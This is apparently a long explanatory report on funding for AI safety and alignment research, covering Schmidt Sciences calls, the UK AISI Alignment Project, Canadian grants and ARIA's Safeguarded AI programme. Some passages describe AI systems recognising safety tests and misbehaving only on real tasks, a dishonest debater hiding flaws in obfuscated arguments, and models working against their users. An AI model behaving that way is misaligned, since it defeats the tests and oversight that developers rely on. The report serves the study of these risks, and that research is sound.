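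The programme funded people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Its recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its risks, and Arvind Narayanan, who is better known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Another recipient, Zico Kolter, sat on OpenAI's board.

*CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) describes two of the projects, both at the University of Illinois. Kang studied how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks by building benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing agents. Such attacks usually take several steps in a row, so an agent that can answer questions about every step may still fail to put them together. Separate questions would not reveal that failure, so it makes sense to test agents on whole tasks.

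Li planned a virtual environment in which algorithms automatically attack AI systems to find failures. She also wanted to learn how much access an evaluator needs for different kinds of test. An evaluator who can only send messages to a model may miss a fault that someone who can examine its internal workings would see. If Li can measure the difference, outside researchers will have better grounds for asking companies for more access than the public product gives. Her results could also show whether the AI Safety Fund's restriction to deployed models made its grantees' tests less reliable.

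Schmidt Sciences described the programme as fundamental science but wanted "concrete, implementable technical methods" for testing and evaluating large language models, and Kang's and Li's projects are experimental. A theorist could answer the call for methods by proving what a test can or cannot show about a model. Work like Vanessa Kosoy's, which starts from the mathematics of idealised learners, would be much harder to present as a testing method.

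The University of Illinois also won its AI Safety Fund grant for studying the cyber risks of AI agents, a subject very close to Kang's. Schmidt Sciences had also given money to that fund. Funding from two programmes can help a promising line of research grow faster or get its results checked. But a second funder with similar questions adds little to the chance of support for a researcher outside the favoured subjects.

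### The Science of Trustworthy AI call

Schmidt Sciences asked broader questions and offered much larger grants in 2026. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* summarises the call, which closed on 17 May and had three aims.

Schmidt Sciences' first aim was to explain and predict misalignment in frontier systems. Even if developers train a model to behave well and add safeguards when they release it, it may have learned goals that make it misbehave in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or over a long conversation.

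The second was better measurement and control. A good test must measure what it is meant to measure, and its results must predict how a model will behave later. A model that has learned to recognise a safety test might pass it and then act differently in ordinary use. The call also covered ways to control what a model learns as well as what it says.

The third aim was to oversee systems that outperform people and whose answers no human can directly check for correctness or safety. This part of the call also covered risks from AI systems that interact with one another.

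These aims are closer to alignment research than most of the AI Safety Fund's topics, and they leave more room for theory. A formal account of why training produces one goal rather than another could contribute to the first aim, and a proof that a weak judge can reliably supervise a stronger system could contribute to the third. But all three aims concern frontier systems, and Schmidt Sciences considered grouping projects under the third aim to make "rapid empirical progress", so a theorist would do better with a partner who could run experiments.

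Applicants could request up to $1 million in the lower tier, or $1 million to $5 million or more in the upper tier, for one to three years in either tier. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious proposals for the upper tier and preferred collaborations among several researchers and laboratories. A $5 million grant would equal half of what it had committed to all 27 projects in 2025.

Large grants make sense if progress depends on computing power and engineers. They also let a group keep people for three years, which was not possible with the AI Safety Fund's one-year projects. But a theorist requesting a single salary would compete in the tier that interested the funder less.

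### The joint call on multi-agent safety

Schmidt Sciences also runs a call with four other funders: the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and the UK research agency ARIA. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the call's subject, the risks that arise when many AI agents work for different people or companies. For example, two rival shops' pricing agents might each obey their owners but still learn to keep prices high together, and tests of either agent alone could miss the problem.

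Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders expected to announce decisions in the autumn. They offered up to $300,000 for exploratory work and $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects, over one or two years. These sums suit small teams better than the upper tier of the Trustworthy AI call does. Independent researchers could apply if they found a fiscal sponsor or non-profit host before receiving the money.

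The selection criteria also suit theory better. Proposals had to be rigorous and produce insights that apply beyond a single case, but they did not have to include experiments on deployed models. Game theory, the mathematics of how separate decision-makers affect one another, is a natural tool for this subject. But the funders had already framed the problem by basing the call on three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. A theorist who thinks all three start from the wrong assumptions would have to persuade the organisations that published them.

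One criterion for reviewers was whether a market failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This bears directly on the worry about companies and their products. If reviewers apply the criterion strictly, Google DeepMind and Google.org will not be paying academics for work that Google would have done anyway. But it is hard to apply strictly, because outsiders rarely know what a company plans to research.

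Applicants also cannot tell in advance whose money they will receive. One or more of the five partners will fund each winner, and each partner may attach its own conditions to the award. A researcher might accept money from a charity or a government agency but not from an AI company, and it is unclear from the call whether they can choose.

Schmidt Sciences usually funds long projects one year at a time and decides on each further year after seeing a progress report. It can pay for several years in advance when a university needs the full sum before hiring a researcher. A researcher without an institution would have to plan on having only the first year's money.

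## Government safety institutes: the Alignment Project and other public grants

Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened on 30 July 2025. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It mainly tests advanced AI systems and informs policymakers about the risks. It had run two smaller grant schemes before this one.

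### The Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

The Systemic Safety Grants came first, with 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, they funded work to protect critical infrastructure and social systems that are starting to rely on AI, such as healthcare, financial markets and transport. A grantee might study what happens to a hospital when an AI system it depends on fails. This is useful safety research, but it isn't alignment research because it doesn't try to make the system do what its users intend.

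The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, offering universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The examples in UK AISI's *Grants* are mostly about security, including cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The fund also accepted other work on developing AI safely, which could include alignment. AISI later invited applicants rejected by either scheme to apply to the Alignment Project.

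The Alignment Project kept most of the Challenge Fund's procedure: a short first application, help from an AISI researcher for shortlisted applicants, and payment in arrears. But its normal maximum grant was £1 million, five times the Challenge Fund's, and AISI also published a long list of research questions for it, many of them mathematical.

### An agenda ordered from theory to experiment

UK AISI wanted proposals on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they attempt them (AI control), and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. Its *Our priority research areas* divides the work by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

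| Area | What it studies, in brief |
|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | How to hide, detect and verify information |
| Computational complexity theory | How much work a problem takes, and what a weak checker can verify |
| Economic theory and game theory | How incentives shape behaviour |
| Probabilistic methods | How to reason about uncertain or rare events |
| Learning theory | What a system will learn from given data |
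| Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | How systems that learn from rewards behave |
| Cognitive science | How people think and judge, including when they supervise AI |
| Interpretability | What happens inside a trained model |
| Benchmark design and evaluation | How to measure a model's behaviour |
| Post-training and elicitation | How to change a trained model or draw out its abilities |
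| AI control | How to use a model safely when it may be working against its users |

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which UK AISI posted on LessWrong, says that AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". This is more convincing for areas at the top of the list, such as cryptography, than for interpretability and benchmarks at the bottom. Several of the funders described above already supported those two, whereas hardly anyone had asked cryptographers for help.

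AISI organised the questions by discipline so that an economist, for example, could go straight to the part written for economists. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. Oliver Habryka had found it difficult to assess Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics, and AISI took a new approach to this problem by trying to bring in whole professions of people who can follow proofs, rather than looking for the few grant evaluators who can.

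The approach favours academics from neighbouring fields over theorists who started out in the alignment community. Agent foundations, for example, has no heading of its own, and someone working on it would have to present the work as learning theory or game theory. But AISI was open to projects outside its list and told applicants it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies.

Two of the fund's advisers, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, argue for "provable guarantees". Lincoln's reason, given on UK AISI's page of advisers, is that a solution has to survive optimisation pressure. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, so it tends to produce behaviour that exploits any gap a safeguard leaves. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test.

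### A problem from complexity theory

Suppose an AI system does a million-step calculation and reports an answer, and its human supervisor has time to check only one step. If the calculation contains a single error, checking a random step will almost certainly miss it.

A second AI system makes the task manageable. If it disagrees with the first about the answer, the supervisor asks both what the calculation looked like after step 500,000. If their accounts differ, there is an error in the first half, and if they match, the error is in the second half. The supervisor then asks about the middle of that half, and keeps halving. After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2 to the 20th power is slightly more than a million. The two systems agree on that step's input but disagree on its output, so the supervisor checks the step and learns which system was wrong.

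If one of the two systems is honest, this procedure always exposes a false answer from the other. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one question. Because the result is a theorem, it holds however clever the dishonest system is.

Most of the work people want from AI is not a calculation with definite steps. The honest system also has to know the right answer at every midpoint. A dishonest system could construct what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument whose flaw neither system can locate, even if the honest one can tell that the conclusion is wrong. A theorist working on this problem has to design debate rules under which the honest system still wins, state exactly what the systems and the supervisor must be able to do, and prove the result.

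The research would produce some pages of mathematics, perhaps with no experiments. It might also prove that no such rules for debate exist under realistic assumptions, which would be useful to know before a developer relied on debate to supervise a powerful system. The AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals would probably have excluded this kind of project.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applications for the first round closed on 10 September 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants. The success rate was at most 7.5%, about a fifth of the Long-Term Future Fund's rate before 2023.

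Applicants wasted less time than that rate suggests, because about 700 of them wrote only a short expression of interest with a rough budget. The 101 shortlisted applicants then had about a month to write a full proposal, and nearly 60% of them won. But the 700, like unsuccessful applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, got no individual feedback.

AISI's researchers reviewed the first applications on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability to deliver. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that a proposal had to pass all five. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with one of these researchers, called a Research Sponsor, who commented on the methods, risks and budget. AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias".

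A proposal needs only one advocate in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, whereas an Alignment Project proposal had to satisfy a panel on every criterion. Unfamiliar theory is therefore more likely to be rejected by the Alignment Project. A sponsor can reduce this risk by helping a mathematician explain the work before the panel reads it. It also helps that, under UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder in the coalition can score proposals by its own criteria, so one funder might see merit where another does not.

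Actionability is the awkward criterion for theorists because it calls for "clear, tangible outputs" that can contribute to practical uses or policy. But AISI accepted research papers as grant outputs and did not favour immediate results over long-term ones, so a proof could meet the criterion if the applicant explained who might use it.

AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the deadline. It did not announce them publicly until February 2026, but winners may have heard much sooner, so the actual wait is unclear. Even the planned wait was about twice the Long-Term Future Fund's earlier median wait.

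### What the grants paid for

The 60 projects come from eight countries, though people applied from 42. AISI says their fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. AISI, its Canadian partners and some of the winners have described the following 11 projects.

| Recipients | Subject | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Incentives and memory in AI systems | Economic theory |
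| Alex Smolin (Toulouse), Piotr Dworczak (Northwestern) | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Economic theory |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Guarantees for groups of AI agents | Game theory |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | How training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system | Mathematical model |
| John Duchi, Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari (Stanford) | What data an agent needs to reflect honest preferences | Statistics |
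| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Whether corrective training can be trusted | Statistics |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Measuring very rare failures | Statistics |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Predictable training methods | Physics and experiments |
| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Testing theories of learning on simulated physics data | Physics and experiments |
| LawZero | A "Scientist AI" that is safe by design | System design |
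| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Models that notice when they are being tested | Experiments |

Four of the 11 seem to be mainly theoretical, or seven if one counts the statistical projects. That is far more than in the AI Safety Fund's second round. Nine went to university researchers, one to a research institute and one to a non-profit, and none was led by an independent researcher. Universities' share of all 60 is probably smaller, because universities, unlike independent researchers, have press offices to advertise their grants.

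Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design, the economics of writing rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce the result the rule-maker wants. Auctions are the usual example. They also work on information design, which concerns what information each person should have. One of their subjects is "memory design". Developers can make an AI system forget what it has done, but employers can't do this to workers.

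A hypothetical example shows why erasing an AI system's memory could matter. A developer gives the system nine secret tests and then one real task. Misbehaving on the real task would gain the system 5 units of whatever it values, but misbehaving on a test would lose it 1 unit. If the system remembers the tests and knows there are nine, it can behave on all of them and misbehave on the real task. If the developer erases its memory after every task, it can only assume that each task has a one in ten chance of being real. Misbehaving is then worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.4 units on average, so the system does better to behave.

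More generally, a system is worse off misbehaving as long as the number of tests per real task, multiplied by the loss on each test, is larger than the gain on the real task. A developer could use such a formula to decide how much testing is enough and to identify when testing cannot work. For example, if a system stood to gain 1,000 units on a real task and lose one on each test, the developer would need more than 1,000 tests for every real task.

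The calculation assumes that the tests look exactly like real tasks, and the project in Tübingen studies models that can tell them apart. The ELLIS Institute (2026) plans to measure this "test awareness", deliberately build models that have it, and find ways to suppress it. The grant pays for five full-time researchers over two years. If models can easily recognise tests, erasing their memory will achieve little, so the theoretical and experimental projects are more closely related than their titles suggest.

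Silverstein and Ganguli study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Developers often picture training as a ball rolling down a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. Today's optimisers reliably find low ground, but nobody can predict which of many valleys the ball will settle in, and two models with equally few errors may behave differently in new situations.

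Silverstein and Ganguli's method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution. In principle, a developer could use this distribution to estimate the odds of reaching one kind of solution rather than another, then change the training to improve those odds. They will test whether the method works at a useful scale and whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. Someone would still have to work out which solutions are aligned, because this cannot be determined by an optimiser alone.

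Jiang's project addresses failures so rare that ordinary tests are unlikely to find them. If a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in a million, a tester who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Even after 3 million conversations without a failure, the tester could conclude only that the rate is below one in a million, at 95% confidence. A service with a billion conversations a day could still have nearly a thousand harmful ones.

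Other fields have tools for estimating the probability of rare events. One method is to split the event into stages. If one conversation in 100 reaches a first warning sign, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those ends in harm, the tester can estimate the probability of each stage from several thousand conversations and multiply the results. This method misses harm that occurs without the warning signs. Brooks (2026) notes in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that people who evaluate language models seldom use such tools, which makes the project a fair example of an underrated area.

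LawZero's Scientist AI has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it develops its own aims. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, also sits on the advisory board that guides the Alignment Project's direction. AISI's rules require reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but AISI presented the LawZero grant as one of three examples of its work without mentioning Bengio's advisory role.

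### Who supplied the £27 million

The coalition announced over £15 million in July 2025 and raised the total to £27 million in February 2026. The table shows how the published contributions relate to these totals.

| Contribution | Amount | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding coalition | Over £15 million | The launch total |
| Canada, through CIFAR | C$1 million | Part of the launch total |
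| Amazon Web Services | £5 million in cloud credits | Unclear whether the launch total includes it |
| Added by February 2026 | £12 million | Brings the total to £27 million |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | Part of the £12 million |

The founding coalition consisted of AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, UK Research and Innovation, the research agency ARIA, and two smaller backers, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The later partners were OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

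Other sources describe several of these sums differently. OpenAI's £5.6 million is the same gift as the $7.5 million in Business Today's report. The "up to $20 million" that Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced was the whole coalition's launch total in dollars, not Schmidt's own share. Canada's $1 million seems to be a single contribution, though it was reported in 2025, in BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, and again in 2026, when CIFAR announced the funded projects.

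Cloud credits can't be used to pay a mathematician's salary, so it matters whether the £15 million launch total included them. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists the £5 million of credits separately from the grants, but AISI's announcements don't make clear whether the credits were part of the total. If they were, as much as a third of it was computing power. Companies could also receive investment in return for shares, but the announcements don't show how much of the total this made up, or how much of the total came from taxpayers.

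Even with those doubts, the fund was large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer, gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project launched with about $20 million. The comparison is rough because it depends on a narrow definition of alignment, and because Open Philanthropy's figure covers one year while the Alignment Project's grants could run for two. The fund was much smaller than ARIA's own programme, Safeguarded AI, which had £59 million.

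### Applying without an employer

AISI said independent researchers were welcome, but its rules required a lead applicant to have a contract of employment with a university, non-profit or company for the whole grant. This excluded most doctoral students from leading a project. At a question session in August 2025, AISI said it would usually pair an independent researcher with an organisation that could receive and manage the money, and would decide each case separately. An independent researcher could also join a project led by someone else as a paid consultant.

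The fund paid monthly in arrears, after the recipient had reported on milestones, though in exceptional cases it would consider a single advance payment. A university can cover a salary for a month or two until the government reimburses it, but a person living on savings may not be able to wait. An independent researcher therefore needed a host that would lend them money as well as handle the paperwork.

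The smallest grant, £50,000, was also more than twice the Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant, so the Alignment Project could not replace small grants for a few months of exploratory work. AISI warned that applicants without evidence of earlier work in their field were less likely to succeed. Each grant agreement was with the researcher's institution and would end if the researcher moved to another university.

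These conditions are normal for public money, and they suit the professors AISI wanted to recruit. Someone like Bergemann already has a salary and a finance office, and needs a grant mainly to pay for colleagues and time. An independent theorist would have found the application rules much less encouraging than the mathematics in the agenda.

### Canada, Australia and the United States

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with a C$27 million research programme that CIFAR runs. The programme's directors said it would begin with known and emerging harms, such as misinformation and threats to privacy, rather than the possibility that AI threatens humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). CIFAR says the programme covers both short- and long-term risks.

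The first grants followed the directors' emphasis. In June 2025 CIFAR gave ten projects C$100,000 each for a year, enough to help support one or two postdoctoral researchers per project. The projects included a tool for detecting foreign interference and a safety system for automated chemistry laboratories, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Perhaps three of the ten concerned alignment. In one, Gillian Hadfield planned to use debate between AI agents to improve their reasoning about social norms. In another, Bengio planned to make language models' explanations more trustworthy.

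A second group of eight projects, worth just over C$1 million in total, drew on the social sciences and humanities. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, describes one close to theoretical alignment research. Clemens Possnig and his colleagues want to use voting rules that record how strong people's preferences are, so that a community can steer a model's behaviour and no group gains by lying about what it wants. Most of the others study persuasion, public trust or governance.

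Canada's four Alignment Project grants are much more mathematical. Jin, Kong, Jiang and Kahn each received C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. Jin's grant is for work on provable guarantees. Jin also shares one of the eight later grants, for a project with a sociologist on teaching AI systems about cultural norms and institutions. Both grants came from the same funder but under different calls, so here too the wording of a call seems to have shaped the research.

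The four grants are small, totalling C$660,000 for the first year. Extending all of them would bring the cost to C$1.32 million, more than Canada pledged. Canada's pledge is less than 4% of the C$27 million programme.

Australia's institute joined the coalition in February 2026, but AISI did not give the amount in its announcement. The US institute is not among the backers, although Transformer noted that the White House had called for similar research funding a week before the launch. The coalition's records would not cover any research grants the US institute may have made separately. The British-led fund had no restriction on nationality, however, and five of the 11 projects in the table above include someone at a US university.

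### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 AISI promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the same, and the fund's website repeated it in March. By August AISI had changed the website, *The Alignment Project*, to read "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI expected to run further academic grant programmes and referred readers to its general grants page, but it did not name a replacement or give a reason.

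The first round may have used all the available money. In February AISI described the £27 million as available for research, but the August page says over £27 million had already been awarded in the first round, an average of about £450,000 per project. If that is accurate, the partners who joined in February helped pay for first-round projects, and a second round would have needed new contributions. The change in wording may also be insignificant, since the government had already described the £27 million in its February announcement as "backing some 60 projects".

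Staff time is another possible constraint. AISI's researchers read more than 800 applications, worked with 101 applicants for several weeks and then had 60 projects to follow, often through monthly calls. Some AISI researchers have also left to found a new organisation, Resolution. AISI has not linked its decision to the workload or the departures, so these explanations are guesses.

The 41 unsuccessful finalists probably lost the most. They had spent weeks improving their proposals with an expert's help, and AISI's rules allowed them to revise and reapply. Anyone who waited for the summer round because of the February announcement lost about half a year. A new programme for academics might suit many of them, but the word "academic" suggests that people without a university post may not be eligible.

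Current grantees can ask for more money, though AISI does not guarantee it. The Canadian projects may get their second year of funding, and the team in Tübingen already has funding for two. The professors among the grantees will keep their salaries, so they could continue this work without another grant, but they also have other subjects to return to. Colleagues they hired with the money may have to find new jobs if the grants are not renewed.

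## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: paying for mathematical guarantees

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's backers, also runs a larger programme called Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million. ARIA is a British public agency that looks for research with large potential benefits that is unlikely to happen without its help. Safeguarded AI opened its first funding call, for theory, in April 2024. The programme's original goal was to let a powerful AI system act in the physical world only when a checked proof showed that its actions were very unlikely to cause harm.

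### One director and one thesis

Each ARIA programme has a director, who publishes a "thesis" arguing that a neglected line of research could succeed and then spends a budget testing it. The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, who had worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He divided his thesis into parts, and ARIA issued a call for proposals on each. These calls resemble those of other funders, except that ARIA expects the projects to fit together and the director can redirect them as the thesis changes.

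Under ARIA's call for theory, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), specialist reviewers give their views, but the programme director leads the selection and has to justify it to colleagues. ARIA expects proposals to "spike", meaning they can be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. The Alignment Project, by contrast, required a pass on every criterion.

A theorist therefore had to convince Dalrymple above all, and it helped that he read difficult mathematics. An appendix to his thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), discussed Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's way of combining three kinds of uncertainty, which they had developed for AI safety. Dalrymple noticed that other researchers had independently reached much the same structure, and asked whether someone could unify the two. ARIA later funded Kosoy's research, which Oliver Habryka had struggled to assess for the Long-Term Future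 Fund.

The method also has drawbacks. ARIA warned that it was unlikely to support theories that clashed with a probabilistic or causal approach to modelling, and it tied every project to a thesis that its author might abandon.

### A model, a specification and a proof

AI companies usually judge a model's safety by testing it on a list of questions, or by asking skilled people to make it misbehave. Dalrymple objected that although a test can reveal a fault, finding none is little evidence that the model is safe. Users will try things that nobody tested, and they can build the model into larger systems that behave differently. He wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite range of starting conditions.

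Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others described the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which an AI system acts, including how its actions change them.
- A safety specification states what must not happen in that model, and how small the probability of it must be.
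- A verifier checks whether the system's proposed behaviour meets the specification, according to the model.

Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper", because it would stand between a powerful AI system and the world.

The verifier only has to check the proof. Another AI system can find it by any method, as long as it produces a certificate, which is a record that a simple program can check. Similarly, finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. People would need to trust the small checking program, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

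In its answers to applicants on the *Safeguarded AI* website, ARIA accepted that an AI might fail to find a proof even when one exists. A gatekeeper would then refuse some safe actions.

Dalrymple also loosened the standard after publishing the first version of his thesis. He had wanted proven upper limits on the probability of harm, but later also accepted some estimates that are certain to be right only with unlimited computation. Real computations are finite, so these estimates provide a weaker guarantee than a proof does.

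### A hypothetical power grid

Suppose an AI system decides each hour how much power to send through a transmission line that overheats above 1,000 megawatts (MW). Demand varies, so the real load will differ from the planned one. The engineers believe these differences follow a bell curve centred on zero. They aren't sure how wide the curve is, but they think its standard deviation is between 20 and 30 MW.

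The world model is then a class of models, one for each possible width. ARIA wanted guarantees that hold for every model in such a class, because people often cannot say how likely each model is to be correct. The specification in this example is that the chance of overheating in any hour must be below 1 in 10,000.

The system proposes sending 900 MW, which leaves a margin of 100 MW. In the most variable model, that is 3.33 standard deviations, and the chance of overheating is about 1 in 2,300. No valid proof can exist, so the gatekeeper blocks the plan. The system then proposes 880 MW, which raises the margin to four standard deviations and lowers the chance to about 1 in 32,000, so the gatekeeper lets the plan through. The gatekeeper would accept any plan below about 888 MW.

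If the system can't produce an acceptable plan with a proof, a backup controller takes over. Dalrymple wanted the backup to be provably safe in a wider range of situations, though it would perform less well.

A real grid has many lines, and if a neural network controls it, nobody can work out the odds of an overload from a table of the bell curve. One kind of certificate for such cases is a "danger score" that is never negative, is at least 1 whenever a line is overloaded, and, from any state of the grid, does not rise on average at the next step. Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. If it starts at 0.0001, the chance that it ever reaches 1, and therefore the chance of an overload, is at most 0.0001. An AI system can search for such a score by training a second neural network, and the verifier then only has to check the three conditions.

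All of these results are about the model. Suppose a heatwave makes demand more variable than the engineers thought possible, with a standard deviation of 50 MW. The approved plan of 880 MW now has about a 1 in 120 chance of overheating the line, roughly 80 times the permitted risk. The proof is still valid, but the model no longer describes the grid. Dalrymple planned to have a monitor compare incoming data with the model. This might catch the change, but the monitor would need to collect some data first, and the line might overheat before then.

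The specification can fail too. It covers only the line, so the system could protect the line by cutting off a hospital. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per hour is also less strict than it sounds, since it permits almost one overload in a year of 8,760 hours.

### How ARIA planned to spend £59 million

The programme originally had three technical areas. The first, which ARIA called "scaffolding", covered theory, software and social questions. The others were machine learning and applications. The table shows ARIA's plans before it changed them in late 2025.

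| Part | Planned money | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5 million for the first year and about £1.9 million for the second | 10 to 16 projects in the first year |
| Software and user interfaces | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 teams |
| Social and legal questions | £3.4 million | 2 to 6 teams |
| Machine learning | £18 million | One non-profit |
| Applications | Part of what remained | Nine teams in the first phase |

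Theory made up about 9% of the budget, or roughly £5.4 million over two years, which was still more than the AI Safety Fund's whole first round.

ARIA began with theory because the other parts depended on it. Engineers describe a power grid with differential equations, while epidemiologists may describe an outbreak as a random process. A lockdown during an outbreak changes when people use electricity, so a proof about the grid may need both models. ARIA wanted one language in which experts could write either kind of model and join them together. Much of the work used category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine. The software teams were due to receive a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation, in September 2026.

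ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the software part of the programme, offered funding to experienced software organisations. They would build the system that stores models and checks proofs, and the screens people would use to inspect them. ARIA planned to review each team after a year and end projects that had no way forward.

The £3.4 million for social and legal questions (a figure from Find a Tender, the government's procurement site) went to six teams, which are listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* website. Four came from small organisations outside universities, including the Institute for Law & AI and the AI & Democracy Foundation. One university project is close to theoretical alignment research. In it, Markus Brill of the University of Warwick is using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to study how to combine different people's views about acceptable risk into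 one specification.

Nine teams studied possible applications, two of them led from Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs move through them. This matters to the programme because a proof is useful only if the model includes what goes wrong in practice.

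### Which theorists got the money

The theory call was unusually well suited to how mathematicians work. Applicants had to say which theorems they hoped to prove, and ARIA counted proving them as success. If a problem turned out to be badly posed or too hard, they could switch to another after discussing it with the director. This flexibility suits theory better than the clear milestones the AI Safety Fund wanted.

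ARIA also planned to survey the researchers confidentially twice a year about how useful they found each other's work, to estimate how much each project added to the group. Colleagues who understand the mathematics can judge this better than most grant evaluators. But the survey would favour people whose ideas others could use quickly. Someone pursuing a separate line of thought might get low ratings even if their ideas later proved right.

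ARIA planned a fairly quick process. Applications closed on 28 May 2024, and applicants were due to get answers six weeks later, on 10 July. Contracts could take another eight weeks. This schedule was slower than the Long-Term Future Fund's had once been, but faster than the one AISI planned for the Alignment Project.

By August 2026, ARIA's Safeguarded AI website listed 22 theory projects. Sixteen were at universities, including three in Italy and Estonia. The other six are the most relevant to researchers without an academic post.

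| Recipient | Subject | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Corfield, independent researcher | Philosophy and applied category theory | Active |
| Matteo Capucci, independent researcher | The theory of specification languages | Active |
| David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | How to combine models of different systems | Active |
| Vanessa Kosoy, Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience | Learning-theoretic AI safety | Closed |
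| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | Programming with category theory | Closed |
| Stefano Gogioso, Hashberg Ltd | Faster verification of neural networks | Closed |

ARIA had invited individuals to apply. Two independent researchers out of 22 is a small share, but more than are known to have led Alignment Project grants.

ARIA has not published the size of each award. If the 22 projects had shared the planned £5.4 million equally, each would have received about £245,000, enough to pay a researcher and perhaps an assistant for two years. The real amounts must vary, since some projects lasted longer.

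"Closed" may mean only that a project finished on time, because the first awards ran until September 2025 and researchers had to apply again for the second year. Three of the four small organisations had closed projects, compared with four of the 16 universities. These numbers are too small to show that ARIA favoured universities, but even a funder well suited to theory did not always provide a second grant. Kosoy's case stands out because Dalrymple had singled out her mathematics before the programme began, though she may not have wanted to continue.

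The programme also brought in many people who had probably never thought of themselves as alignment researchers. Nobuko Yoshida, for instance, had a project on specifying how separate computer processes communicate. Her subject could help people state and check what an AI system should do, and it counts as theoretical alignment research on a broad definition. Agent foundations got much less support. Kosoy's project was the clearest example, and most of the others had little to do with what goals an AI system might have.

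### The £18 million award that ARIA cancelled

The largest planned award was for machine learning. One organisation would train AI systems to write world models, find proofs and control machines in ways that a verifier could check. Bengio, the programme's scientific director, and Dalrymple were to support this work.

ARIA's call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), excluded companies and universities from running the work directly because ARIA doubted they could meet its standards for governance and security. Applicants had to set up or provide a British non-profit with strong protection against theft. Dalrymple feared the results could also help people misuse AI, because a method for making a system reliably meet any specification would work for a harmful one too. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other donors, a condition similar to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Matching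 Pledges.

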